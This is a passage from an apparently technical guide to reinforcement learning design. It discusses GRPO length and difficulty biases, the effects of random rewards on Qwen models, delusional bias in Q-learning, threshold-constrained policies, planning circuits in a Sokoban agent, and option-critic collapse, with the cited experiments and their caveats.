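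Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second bias, towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In a group of eight answers with one right, the average size of the advantage is 0.22 before the division and 0.66 after it. With four right, it is 0.5 before and 1 after. The division thus raises the weight of the hard question from 44% to 66% of the balanced one's. Only answers with the rarer outcome in each group receive larger advantages than answers to balanced questions, so the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates the effect when it says that such questions receive larger advantages in general.

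The corrected estimator, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), leaves out both divisions. It uses reward minus group mean as the advantage and divides every answer's total by the same constant. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their length. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, with no loss of accuracy. A designer who saw only the GRPO run could easily have taken the extra length for deeper reasoning.

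The researchers also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, whose formula does not divide by answer length. All five did so in the code.

Later work confirms the direction of the length bias but disagrees about how much it matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the bias independently and traced much of it to training on wrong answers. *R²PO* (2026) measured a small effect, though early in training. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias is more serious in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of the whole answer instead of each token.

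Another variant, DAPO, gives every token in the batch the same weight, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives ten times the total penalty of a wrong answer of 100 tokens (*λ-GRPO*, 2025). Each of these choices influences how long the answers become, even though none of them is part of the reward.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4% before training:

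| An answer earned a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 |
| it matched the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three-quarters as much gain as correct rewards. Other models did not respond this way. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and random or wrong rewards left the Llama models unchanged or made them worse.

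Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0% of the time. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of the answers contained code. If accuracy for each kind of answer stayed the same, this shift would add about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" was enough to raise its score to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so strengthening this tendency would have made that model less accurate.

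It is harder to explain why random rewards should strengthen any habit, because the average advantage is zero for every answer. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but in the February 2026 revision they attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by a set fraction, typically 20%. A token at 50% can then gain 10 percentage points in one update, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. When the researchers turned clipping off, they saw no reliable improvement from random rewards.

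Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part is random and tends to cancel out over many updates, while a small bias can accumulate.

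Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that already answers most questions correctly. As evidence, they report that a stronger version of Llama rose from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps of unclipped training, before the run became unstable and accuracy collapsed. But under their formulas, the expected push towards correct answers is exactly zero at every level of accuracy, so the argument can explain why strong models suffer less damage but not why they improve.

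Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training with spurious rewards leads Qwen to retrieve stored answers.

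The starting score of 49.4% was also unusually low. Liu and colleagues found that the untrained model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's standard template, but 69.0% when given the question alone. Random rewards brought the model to about 71%, so much of the apparent gain may only have recovered ability that the template had suppressed. Correct rewards brought it to a clearly higher 78.5%.

Memorised tests and poor templates do not explain everything, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after some training on more specialised data. They started at 2.5% and 13.5%. Both trained on exactly the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination. The mean gains in percentage points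 were:

| Who wrote the answers | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the difference must come from the model being trained. Individual runs varied widely. One run of the later checkpoint reached 80% after training on the earlier one's answers, although the average gain from that data was only 4.5 points. This variation may explain why Wu and colleagues, who also used new problems, saw instability where Mao and colleagues saw some large gains.

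The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the cause unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The studies do agree that the starting model can matter as much as the reward. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that the task matters too, since random and wrong rewards helped Llama on two kinds of problem but not on the others tested.

### What to compare before choosing

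The small, exactly solved version of a task used to test a policy can also be used to compare algorithms, provided that each trains on the same reward and the same number of environment steps or sampled answers. If several very different algorithms produce the same structure, as in the bang-bang experiments of Seyde and colleagues, the cause is probably the reward or the task. If only one algorithm produces it, the cause is more likely that algorithm's update rule.

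Each policy should be tested with the same method of choosing actions that it will have in use. For Q-learning and SARSA, this means setting exploration to its final level. For a policy trained with an entropy bonus, it means deciding whether the policy will sample its actions or always take the most probable one. In the cliff-walking task, the ranking of Q-learning and SARSA reverses when exploration stops.

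The comparison also needs several runs of each algorithm. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of GRPO in which the number of answers per question, called the group size, hardly changes the average course of training, but smaller groups make training noisier. The paper's experiments with three models and two group sizes broadly agreed with this. If one run with groups of 4 does worse than one with groups of 16, the difference may therefore be noise.

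For language models, the comparison also needs controls that cost little:

- The untrained model with its best prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt.
- A run with random rewards. If it gains nearly as much as the real reward, the gain says little about the reward.
- A model from another family, and problems written after both models were trained.
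- The lengths of right and wrong answers, recorded separately. The overall average can hide the length bias, because right answers may get shorter while wrong ones get longer.

Finally, the designer should measure how often the intended behaviour occurs before training. If it appears in 1% of answers and the algorithm samples eight answers per question, about 92% of these groups of eight will not contain it. Improving the starting policy will then probably help more than changing the algorithm.

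## Choosing the policy network and the structure to build into it

A policy network's architecture limits which policies training can produce, and no reward or algorithm can produce a policy that the network cannot represent. The architecture also affects whether training finds the intended policy among those the network can represent, and which parts of the network produce the behaviour. A designer can restrict the architecture so that every policy it can represent has the intended structure.

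### When no weights give the intended policy

Suppose an agent values actions using a single weight w, and each state has one feature f. Continuing is worth wf and stopping is worth 0, so the agent continues when wf is positive. If two states have features of 0.8 and 0.5, the agent takes the same action in both, whatever w is. If the features are 0.8 and −1, any nonzero w makes it continue in one state and stop in the other, so it cannot continue in both.

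Q-learning can fail to find the best of the policies that remain. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, by Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, gives an example with four states in a row, in each of which the agent can go on or stop. Going on moves the agent to the next state, and going on from the fourth ends the episode with a reward of 2. Stopping ends the episode with no reward, except in the first state, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to the fourth state instead of ending the episode. There is no discounting.

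Going on in every state would earn 2, but no available policy goes on in both the second and third states, because they share the weight w and have features of 0.8 and −1. The best available policy stops in the first state and goes on in the fourth, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Q-learning, with an agent that explores half the time, settles on a policy that stops in both the first and fourth states and earns 0.3.

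This happens because of how the updates change w. The fourth state also has a feature of −1, so the best available policy can use w = −2, which correctly values going on from the third and fourth states at 2. The target for going on from the second state is the highest value in the third, which is 2, but the network's estimate is 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6. The update therefore raises w, which lowers the values in the third and fourth states that the target was based on. Training settles at w ≈ −0.235. The agent then stops in the fourth state, because the estimated value of going on is only 0.235 and that of stopping is 0.279. The estimate for stopping is higher because it shares a second weight with stopping in the first state.

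Lu and colleagues call this delusional bias. Each target uses the value of the best action in the next state, even if no setting of the weights could choose all of these actions together. If training works through the states from the fourth back to the first, Q-learning values going on from the first state at 2, a return that no available policy achieves. The bias can also distort the effect of the discount factor. In another of their examples, training with γ = 0 leads to a better policy than training with γ = 1, even when policies are scored by undiscounted return.

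Their remedy stores, with each value, the set of weights under which that value is possible, and discards combinations that no weights can produce. They prove that it finds the best available policy when the program keeps these values in a table, but the bookkeeping is impractical for a large network. A bigger network can remove a particular conflict, though any network of fixed size still has some set of choices that it cannot make together. In the example, a separate weight for going on from the first two states would be enough to remove the conflict.

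Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, tested a cheaper remedy on Atari games. When a target uses the value of action b in the next state x′, they add a penalty proportional to

Σ over actions a of max(0, Q(x′, a) − Q(x′, b))

The penalty is zero if the updated network still ranks b highest in x′. They took networks that had already trained on 200 million frames, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on 4 million more. They compared the result with networks that received the same extra training without the penalty. The penalised version scored at least 10% higher in 16 of the 59 games, 1% to 10% higher in 19, and more than 1% lower in 8. Scores differed little in the other 16.

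Since both versions used the same frozen features, better features cannot explain the gains. But the scores do not measure how often targets conflicted, and the penalty may also have helped by making training more stable. A strong penalty can do harm by committing the network to actions it chose when its values were still inaccurate. In the game Alien, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 improved the score, but raising it to 100 or 1,000 reduced it.

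Su and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods may not have this bias, which is a reason to prefer them when the network has to be small. To find out whether the network is the obstacle, a designer can solve a small version of the task exactly and train the network to copy the optimal actions. If it cannot copy them even with long training, it probably cannot represent the policy. If the network copies them but reinforcement learning still fails, the next things to check are the algorithm, the exploration and the training budget.

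### Adding an offset in training and removing it afterwards

A learned behaviour may depend on a part that the designer plans to remove, even when the network can represent that behaviour. For example, some designers add an offset to the agent's actions during training, such as one from an existing controller, and remove it before deployment. The offset changes which states the agent visits, so its effect does not cancel along a path as potential-based shaping terms do.

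Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Action Shaping*, asked when such an offset can be removed without loss. They started from an ordinary policy network, in which hidden layers turn the state into a list of features z and a linear output layer, the base head, turns z into an action. They then added a second linear head and a single number α, the gate, which scales its output:

action = f(μ + αh), with μ = Wz + b and h = W′z + b′

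The function f keeps the action within its limits. The weights of the new head start at zero and the gate starts within 0.01 of zero, so the extra part has no effect at first. Training then adjusts everything together, with no penalty on the offset αh and no schedule for removing it.

They tested this on 20 simulated control tasks with SAC and TD3 (another off-policy actor-critic method), using five runs of a million steps for each. The gate typically opened early in training and later fell back towards zero. Removing the added head at the end of training lowered normalised return by 0.006 under TD3 and 0.001 under SAC, on a scale fixed separately for each task. The head had contributed during training, however. On six of the tasks, removing it when the offset was largest lowered TD3's return by 0.09, and TD3 scored 0.077 higher over the 20 tasks with the head than without it. The base head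 had evidently taken over what the added head was doing, which the paper calls absorption.

The base head can take over completely because the sum of two linear functions of z is linear. With weights W + αW′ and constants b + αb′, it produces exactly the same actions alone. Chen and colleagues varied the design to test whether this exact match is necessary:

| Added head | Base | Return lost on removal |
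|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0.003 |
| Linear, sending no gradient to the shared layers | Linear | 0.0004 |
| Linear, with its own hidden layers | Linear | 0.22 (TD3), 0.55 (SAC) |
| Nonlinear, with 16, 64 or 256 units | Linear | 0.44 to 0.78 |
| Linear | Nonlinear, with 64 units | 0.38 (TD3), 0.35 (SAC) |
| Linear | Nonlinear plus a linear path | −0.0002 |
| Linear | Frozen at its initial weights | 0.20 (TD3), 0.25 (SAC) |

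The last row covers all 20 tasks and the others cover six. The two rows with a nonlinear base are the most informative. A nonlinear layer of 64 units can approximate a linear offset, but it did not replace one in these experiments. When the researchers added a linear path to the same layer, which let it match the offset exactly, removing the offset did not reduce performance.

### Why more capacity did not help

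Suppose a base weight is 2, the matching weight in the added head is 1, and the gate is 0.5. The combined weight is 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. If the head's weight stays at 1, a base weight of 2.25 with a gate of 0.25 also gives 2.5, as does a base weight of 2.5 with the gate closed (0). All three settings produce the same policy and therefore the same loss. They lie on a line of constant loss that leads to a closed gate.

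An exact gradient has no component along a flat line, so it would not move the gate, but training uses noisy gradients. A random change in the added head's weights affects the action in proportion to α, so noise disturbs the policy less when the gate is nearly closed. Chen and colleagues prove that the noise makes the gate drift to zero in a simplified setting with fixed features, noisy targets and very small steps. The head's own weights shrink much more slowly.

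The proof does not cover the full agents, which used a different optimiser and learned their values during training. Their behaviour still matched the prediction. The gate fell by a median of 98% from its peak, while the added head usually kept more than half of its size. The gate also closed sooner with batches of 64 than with batches of 1,024 in five of six comparisons. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so this is the expected result if noise drives the drift.

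A nonlinear added head has no such line, whatever its width, because no weights of a linear base reproduce its output. In principle, the shared hidden layers could change until the offset became linear in their features, but this did not happen even with three times as much training. Removing the 64-unit head after this longer training reduced performance by 0.91.

Despite these results, an offset from a hand-written controller may not disappear by itself. A controller that computes its output from the raw observations need not be a linear function of the features z, so it is closer to the added head with its own hidden layers, which the base did not absorb. Even with a linear head, the offset fell below a tenth of its peak by the end of training in only 7 of the 20 tasks under TD3 and 13 under SAC. In the remaining tasks, removing it lowered the score by about 0.03. A designer should therefore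 record the size of the offset during training and score the policy without it before relying on its removal.

### Searching only among threshold policies

When theory establishes the form of the optimal policy, a designer can build a network or table that can produce only that form. The structure then holds in every state, including those the agent never visits in training, and the agent only has to learn the remaining parameters.

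Roy, Borkar and colleagues (2019), in *Online Reinforcement Learning of Optimal Threshold Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this to a queue with several classes of customers. They prove that the optimal policy accepts a class only while the number of customers present is below a threshold, and that a class that pays more has a threshold at least as high. Their algorithm, SALMUT, learns the thresholds directly:

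1. It acts according to the current thresholds and updates a table of state values, using large steps.
2. It moves the threshold of the class that has just arrived in the direction that should raise the average reward, using much smaller steps. The values therefore have time to adjust to each set of thresholds.
3. If a threshold now exceeds that of a better-paying class, it lowers it to restore the order.

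Step 2 needs a slope, but a threshold rule jumps from accepting to refusing. For this calculation, the algorithm replaces the jump at threshold τ with a smooth probability of refusing when s customers are present:

1 / (1 + e^−(s − τ − 0.5))

In the test problem, five servers and five waiting places served two classes with rewards of 20 and 10. This gives about a million possible policies (2²⁰), of which only 66 have thresholds in the right order. SALMUT's average reward settled after 426 iterations, compared with 1,180 for Q-learning and 580 for a method that learns the value of the state just after each decision. With slower servers, SALMUT took 580 iterations and the other two methods took 1,180 each. SALMUT was therefore 1.4 to 2.8 times as fast, a far smaller gain than the reduction in the number of policies, because Q-learning does not try policies one by one and SALMUT still has to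 learn the state values.

In many problems the right threshold depends on other information. Nakhleh and Hou (2022), in *DeepTOP*, train a network to output the threshold. In one task, a station charges electric cars as the price of electricity varies. The network receives the charge still needed and the time left before the car leaves, written together as v, and outputs the highest price μ(v) worth paying. The station charges when the current price is below μ(v). So whatever the network's weights are, if the station doesn't charge at one price, it won't charge at a higher price for the same v.

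A small change in μ(v) alters the action only when the price is almost exactly at the threshold. Nakhleh and Hou prove that the policy gradient therefore depends only on values at that point. For each v, the threshold moves in proportion to

Q(μ(v), v, charge) − Q(μ(v), v, wait)

weighted by how often that situation occurs. If charging at the threshold price is better than waiting, the threshold rises. A second network learns these action values from stored experience.

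After about 2,000 steps, the learned policy earned almost the same as the known optimal rule for this charging problem. DeepTOP also outperformed TD3 and a related algorithm, DDPG, on this task, an inventory task and a production task. It did better than SALMUT on the production task, the only one where SALMUT could run. But TD3 and DDPG are designed for continuous actions, and all three tasks have only two actions, so a comparison with DQN would have shown more clearly how much the threshold structure contributed.

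A threshold policy can also need very little computation. Bura, Bobbili and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Media Streaming at the Wireless Edge*, train a policy to decide which devices on a wireless network should get priority for video. For a given number of past interruptions, the optimal rule in their model gives a device priority when its store of downloaded video is below a threshold. They represent this rule with a single artificial neuron and prove that their training method converges to the optimum. A decision takes 10 to 15 microseconds, compared with 50 to 60 for an unstructured neural network. Learning was also about four times faster than with a single policy for all devices. That gain came from splitting the problem into one problem per device, with a shared penalty for using priority, so it does not measure the benefit of thresholds alone. In over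 50 hours of tests with YouTube on real equipment, viewing quality was more than 30% higher than without priorities.

### When the threshold assumption is wrong

If the optimal policy is not a threshold policy, SALMUT can still learn the best threshold policy, or at least one that no small change of the thresholds improves. That policy may be much worse than the optimum. Suppose a machine is equally often in a state of light, moderate or severe wear, whether or not it is repaired. Repairing it loses 1 under light wear, gains 2 under moderate wear and loses 3 under severe wear, when it will soon need replacing anyway. The best policy repairs only under moderate wear. A threshold policy, which has to repair at every wear level above its threshold, does best by never repairing, because repairing from moderate wear upwards gains 2 but loses 3.

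The false assumption about severe wear therefore also leads to the wrong action under moderate wear. Convergence doesn't reveal the error, because the algorithm converges just as it would if the assumption were true. A designer can detect the problem by training an unrestricted policy on a small version of the task and comparing the returns.

The same risk applies to a network that outputs an order-up-to level instead of an order, because it can represent only base-stock policies. Maggiar and colleagues report that this design improves performance in the simple inventory problem where a base-stock policy is optimal, but warn that small changes to the problem can make the design unsuitable. For instance, QuantEcon's shop would pay the fixed charge after every period with a sale if it followed a base-stock policy.

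A monotonic network allows many more policies than a base-stock formula. Its weights and internal functions guarantee that the output never rises when a chosen input rises. But it cannot guarantee the other known properties of orders with delivery delays. For example, an extra unit of stock should reduce the order by at most one unit. Maggiar and colleagues add that monotonic networks tend to be either less expressive or difficult to train.

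### Penalising departures from a known structure

Maggiar and colleagues chose to keep an ordinary network and penalise it when it breaks a proven rule. They write each rule as an inequality g ≤ 0 on the slopes of the order. For the rule that an order must not rise with stock, g is the slope itself. The training reward for each period becomes

reward − λ × Σ max(0, g)²

This rule adds a penalty of 0.09λ if one more unit on the shelf raises the order by 0.3 units, and no penalty if the order falls. The software that calculates gradients for training also calculates the slopes, so the extra computation is small. The designer can add or remove a rule without changing the network.

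In the simulated tests, the penalty hardly changed the average reward for weights λ from 100 to 1,000,000. The largest drop in reward occurred with the highest weight and the longest delivery delay. The penalty slowed learning in that case, and training stopped after a fixed number of rounds, so unfinished training may explain part of the drop.

The more important test was on the Ecuadorian grocery data, where a few policies trained without a penalty had failed badly. With the penalty, the typical policy improved most when training data were scarce:

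| Products in training | Median reward, no penalty | Median reward, penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,119 | 2,134 | 0.69% |
| 500 | 2,180 | 2,184 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 2,198 | 2,200 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 2,240 | 2,240 | 0.00% |

The median does not reflect the penalty's main benefit, which was to prevent those rare failures. A penalised policy was trained on the same products as the policy that kept buying after the earthquake. The two behaved similarly at ordinary stock levels, but the penalised one stopped buying when stock was very high. The exact effect on the mean is uncertain because the paper's mean rewards for penalised policies match its median rewards for unpenalised ones to the last digit at several sample sizes, which suggests a copying error.

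This robustness was observed in the experiment but is not guaranteed, because the program checks the slopes only in states that the policy visits during training. The network may not behave the same way in other states. A designer can also apply the penalty to states sampled evenly from the whole range that the system could reach, which checks the structure more widely but still only at the sampled points.

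A penalty can do less damage than a fixed form when the assumed rule is false, provided that its weight is moderate. Suppose the best slope is really 0.3, and using a slope of m instead reduces the return by k(m − 0.3)². If the designer wrongly penalises positive slopes by λm², the best compromise is

m = 0.3k / (k + λ)

The slope is 0.27, close to the right value, when λ is k/9, but only 0.03 when λ is 9k, where the penalty works almost like a fixed constraint. Maggiar and colleagues used rules they knew to be correct, so their experiments do not show how much harm a false rule would do. A practical check is to retrain with a much smaller λ. If the return rises and the policy breaks the rule in states it often visits, the rule probably does not hold for that system.

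### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on how well the theory matches the system in which the policy will run:

- **Use a constrained network** if a proof covers the actual costs, delays and actions, and if experience is expensive or mistakes in unfamiliar states would be serious. Constrain only what the proof covers. DeepTOP, for example, forces charging to stop above some price but leaves the network free to decide how that price depends on the deadline.
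- **Use a penalty** if the theory gives only inequalities, or if the real system differs somewhat from the model in the proof. This is most useful when training data are limited and later conditions may differ from them. Start with a moderate weight and raise it only if violations remain and the return does not suffer.
- **Use a free network** if the supposed structure is only a rule of thumb, or if training already covers the full range of states in which the policy will work. Test its structure afterwards, including in states it rarely visits.

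Before adopting a constraint or a strong penalty, the designer should train both the restricted and the unrestricted network several times on a version of the problem small enough to solve exactly. If the unrestricted network gets clearly more reward, the restriction probably excludes good policies. If both fall well short of the optimum, the designer should check whether each network can learn to copy the optimal actions before changing the reward or training for longer.

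## Designing networks that can learn to plan or to use subroutines

A designer can build a threshold into a network, but planning and reusable subroutines are much harder to guarantee. Designers usually give the network the parts it would need, such as memory and time to compute, and see whether it learns to use them. In one well-studied case, agents trained on Sokoban learned to plan without being directly rewarded for planning. In another, the option-critic, an architecture with explicit places for subroutines, often had no subroutines after training.

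### A network with room for a plan

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on 900,000 levels with an actor-critic algorithm. The agent's reward was −0.1 for each move, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target and 10 for finishing the level.

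The network, called DRC(3,3), has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Every layer combines the numbers at a square with those at neighbouring squares. The network runs all three layers three times before each move and carries the results over to the next move, so it can build on its earlier computation.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To look for such plans, they trained a probe to predict whether a box would later leave a given square, and in which direction. The probe received only the network's activations for that square, yet did far better than a probe given the raw image of the board. On difficult levels, a similar probe by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps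 before they happened.

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, then altered the network's activity to delete the short route from the plan and add the first step of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route. For comparison, they made random changes of similar size.

| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
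|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, using the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's own route, random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Route of a box, using the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Route of a box, random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect single pushes on difficult standard levels and succeeded in 49.3% of attempts. For 82.5% of pushes, at least one of the three other directions worked. Some failed attempts would have trapped the box. Changing the predicted direction of the agent's own steps worked much less often, which suggests that the network plans mainly in terms of pushes.

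### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual channels and weights. A path channel for "right", for example, is strongly active at squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square. It builds a plan in four steps:

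1. The network activates path channels next to the boxes and targets.
2. Its weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a path more strongly in a straight line than round a corner.
3. A path that runs into a wall produces negative activity there. The same weights carry it back along the path and erase the dead end, so another route can grow.
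4. Where two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

The researchers tested this account by altering parts of the network. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels before each move reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. When they removed the weights through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. The network could solve long zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares, but on larger ones the activity faded before the path was complete. The account helped the researchers fix this: multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

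The network usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to its target first, not because they earn more reward. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so a shorter route is better, but the activity in the path channels does not measure length. In the experiment that showed this, the researchers started the network with two nearly complete routes, of 13 and 7 squares, and it chose the longer one.

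The explanation is still incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent or an obstacle by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers found similar channels and weights in four more training runs, but these all used the same architecture and game. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory, and in a small version of Pac-Man, though nobody has traced the mechanism in those cases in the same detail.

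It's also unclear whether the network searches, in the sense of comparing several plans by their predicted value. The 2024 study found no values attached to individual plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The 2025 study found competing pieces of path and interpreted their strength as a kind of value. The disagreement is partly about how complete a plan must be before comparing it with another counts as search.

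### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this gives the network time to finish its plan. Most circles begin within the first five moves. When the researchers showed the network the same board for six steps before letting it act, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. These "thinking steps" also raised the success rate by 4.7%, mainly by preventing hasty pushes.

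Plans also improved about 60% faster during circles than at comparable moments outside them. This is weaker evidence because the plans were worse when the circles began and so had more room to improve.

The most direct test was to train new agents that could also stand still, for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did so instead of circling, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Most of the circling therefore seems to be a way of waiting. Waiting can be worthwhile because six extra steps reduce the reward by 0.6, while finishing a level adds 10. Without discounting, the delay increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 6 percentage points.

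### How the option-critic learns subroutines

An option consists of a policy for choosing actions, a set of states in which it may start, and a termination function β(s), which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching state s. A higher-level policy picks an option, lets it run until it ends, and then picks again.

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to learn the options' policies and termination functions from the task reward alone. The designer specifies only the number of options. Let Q(s, o) be the expected return from continuing option o in state s, and V(s) the expected return from choosing an option afresh. The termination gradient changes the parameters of β in proportion to

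−[Q(s, o) − V(s)] × gradient of β(s)

The option becomes less likely to end in states where continuing is better than choosing again, and more likely to end in states where continuing is worse.

Bacon and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The learned options tended to end near the doorways, although the reward did not mark these as places to stop. When they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the agent with options recovered faster than agents without them.

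### Two ways for options to collapse

Options can shrink until each lasts a single step. Suppose the higher-level policy always picks the best option, and three options have values Q of 5.00, 4.99 and 4.97 in some state. The state's value V is then 5.00, so Q − V is 0, −0.01 or −0.03. Because Q − V is never positive, the updates can make an option more likely to end but never less likely. The value estimates are noisy, so the current option will often appear slightly worse than another, and these small updates add up.

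The opposite failure is a single option that never ends. Nothing prevents one option's policy from learning the whole task. Once that option is the best in every state, the higher-level policy always picks it, and the others are no longer trained.

A single task gives no reason to avoid either outcome, because an optimal policy does not need options. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes that options trained only to maximise return will tend to disappear in the long run.

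Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, therefore add a deliberation cost η, which the agent pays whenever an option ends and it has to choose again. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, the average cost per step is

(1 − γκ)η

With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, an option that always ends after one step (κ = 0) incurs a penalty of 0.02 per step. The penalty falls to about 0.002 at κ = 0.9 and to 0.0004 at κ = 0.99.

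The cost also changes the termination gradient, which now uses Q − V + η, with the cost included in Q and V. If the three options above still have the same values, the terms become 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01. Training now makes the option worth 4.99 less likely to end, but it still makes the one worth 4.97 more likely to end, because switching from it gains 0.03, which is more than the cost of 0.02. If η is too high, no switch gains more than η, and the agent stays with one option.

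Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, produced both kinds of collapse by varying a similar penalty. A simulated robot had to cross four rooms, and they trained it five times at each setting:

| Penalty | Average option length | Shortest path found | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 31.4 | 92,000 |
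| 0.01 | 5.0 | 32.0 | 113,000 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 240,000 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 500,000 (the limit) |

With no penalty, the options lasted one step, but the robot still found a short path and converged fastest. The difference in speed between the first two rows may be noise, since the average for a penalty of 0.01 ranged from 113,000 to 175,000 steps across the paper's experiments in this maze. In another experiment, forcing every option to end after one step slowed learning by about 46% but hardly changed the final path. Longer options may therefore have helped the robot learn faster, but they did not improve the finished policy.

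A fixed penalty needs careful tuning, and the best value may differ between states. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) instead learns a separate cost for each state-option pair.

### Choosing how long an option will last

In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) replace the termination function with a duration that the controller picks along with the option. In their method, SOL, the duration can be 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps. Training includes an entropy bonus for both choices.

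Suppose the best plan is to run one option for 16 steps. The controller can choose it once for 16 steps, twice for 8, four times for 4, eight times for 2 or sixteen times for 1. All five earn the same reward apart from discounting, so the entropy bonus favours choosing each duration 20% of the time over always choosing 1 step. Henaff and colleagues did not see the controller collapse into single steps, but they reported no experiment without the bonus, so it is unclear how much the bonus contributed. The bonus works only because it applies to each choice separately. If it counted towards the return, as in SAC, the controller could collect it more often by choosing shorter durations.

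SOL also differs from the option-critic in giving each option its own reward. In the game TreasureDash, the agent has 40 steps to collect gold worth 1 per piece, and can end the game by taking a staircase worth 20. The best plan is to collect 8 pieces in 16 steps and then walk 24 steps to the stairs, for a total of 28. Henaff and colleagues rewarded one option for gold and another for reaching the stairs. SOL scored close to 28, and its controller learned to run the gold option for exactly 16 steps. The other agents scored between 20 and 23, including one that had options but only the task reward, and one that had no options and trained on the sum of all the rewards.

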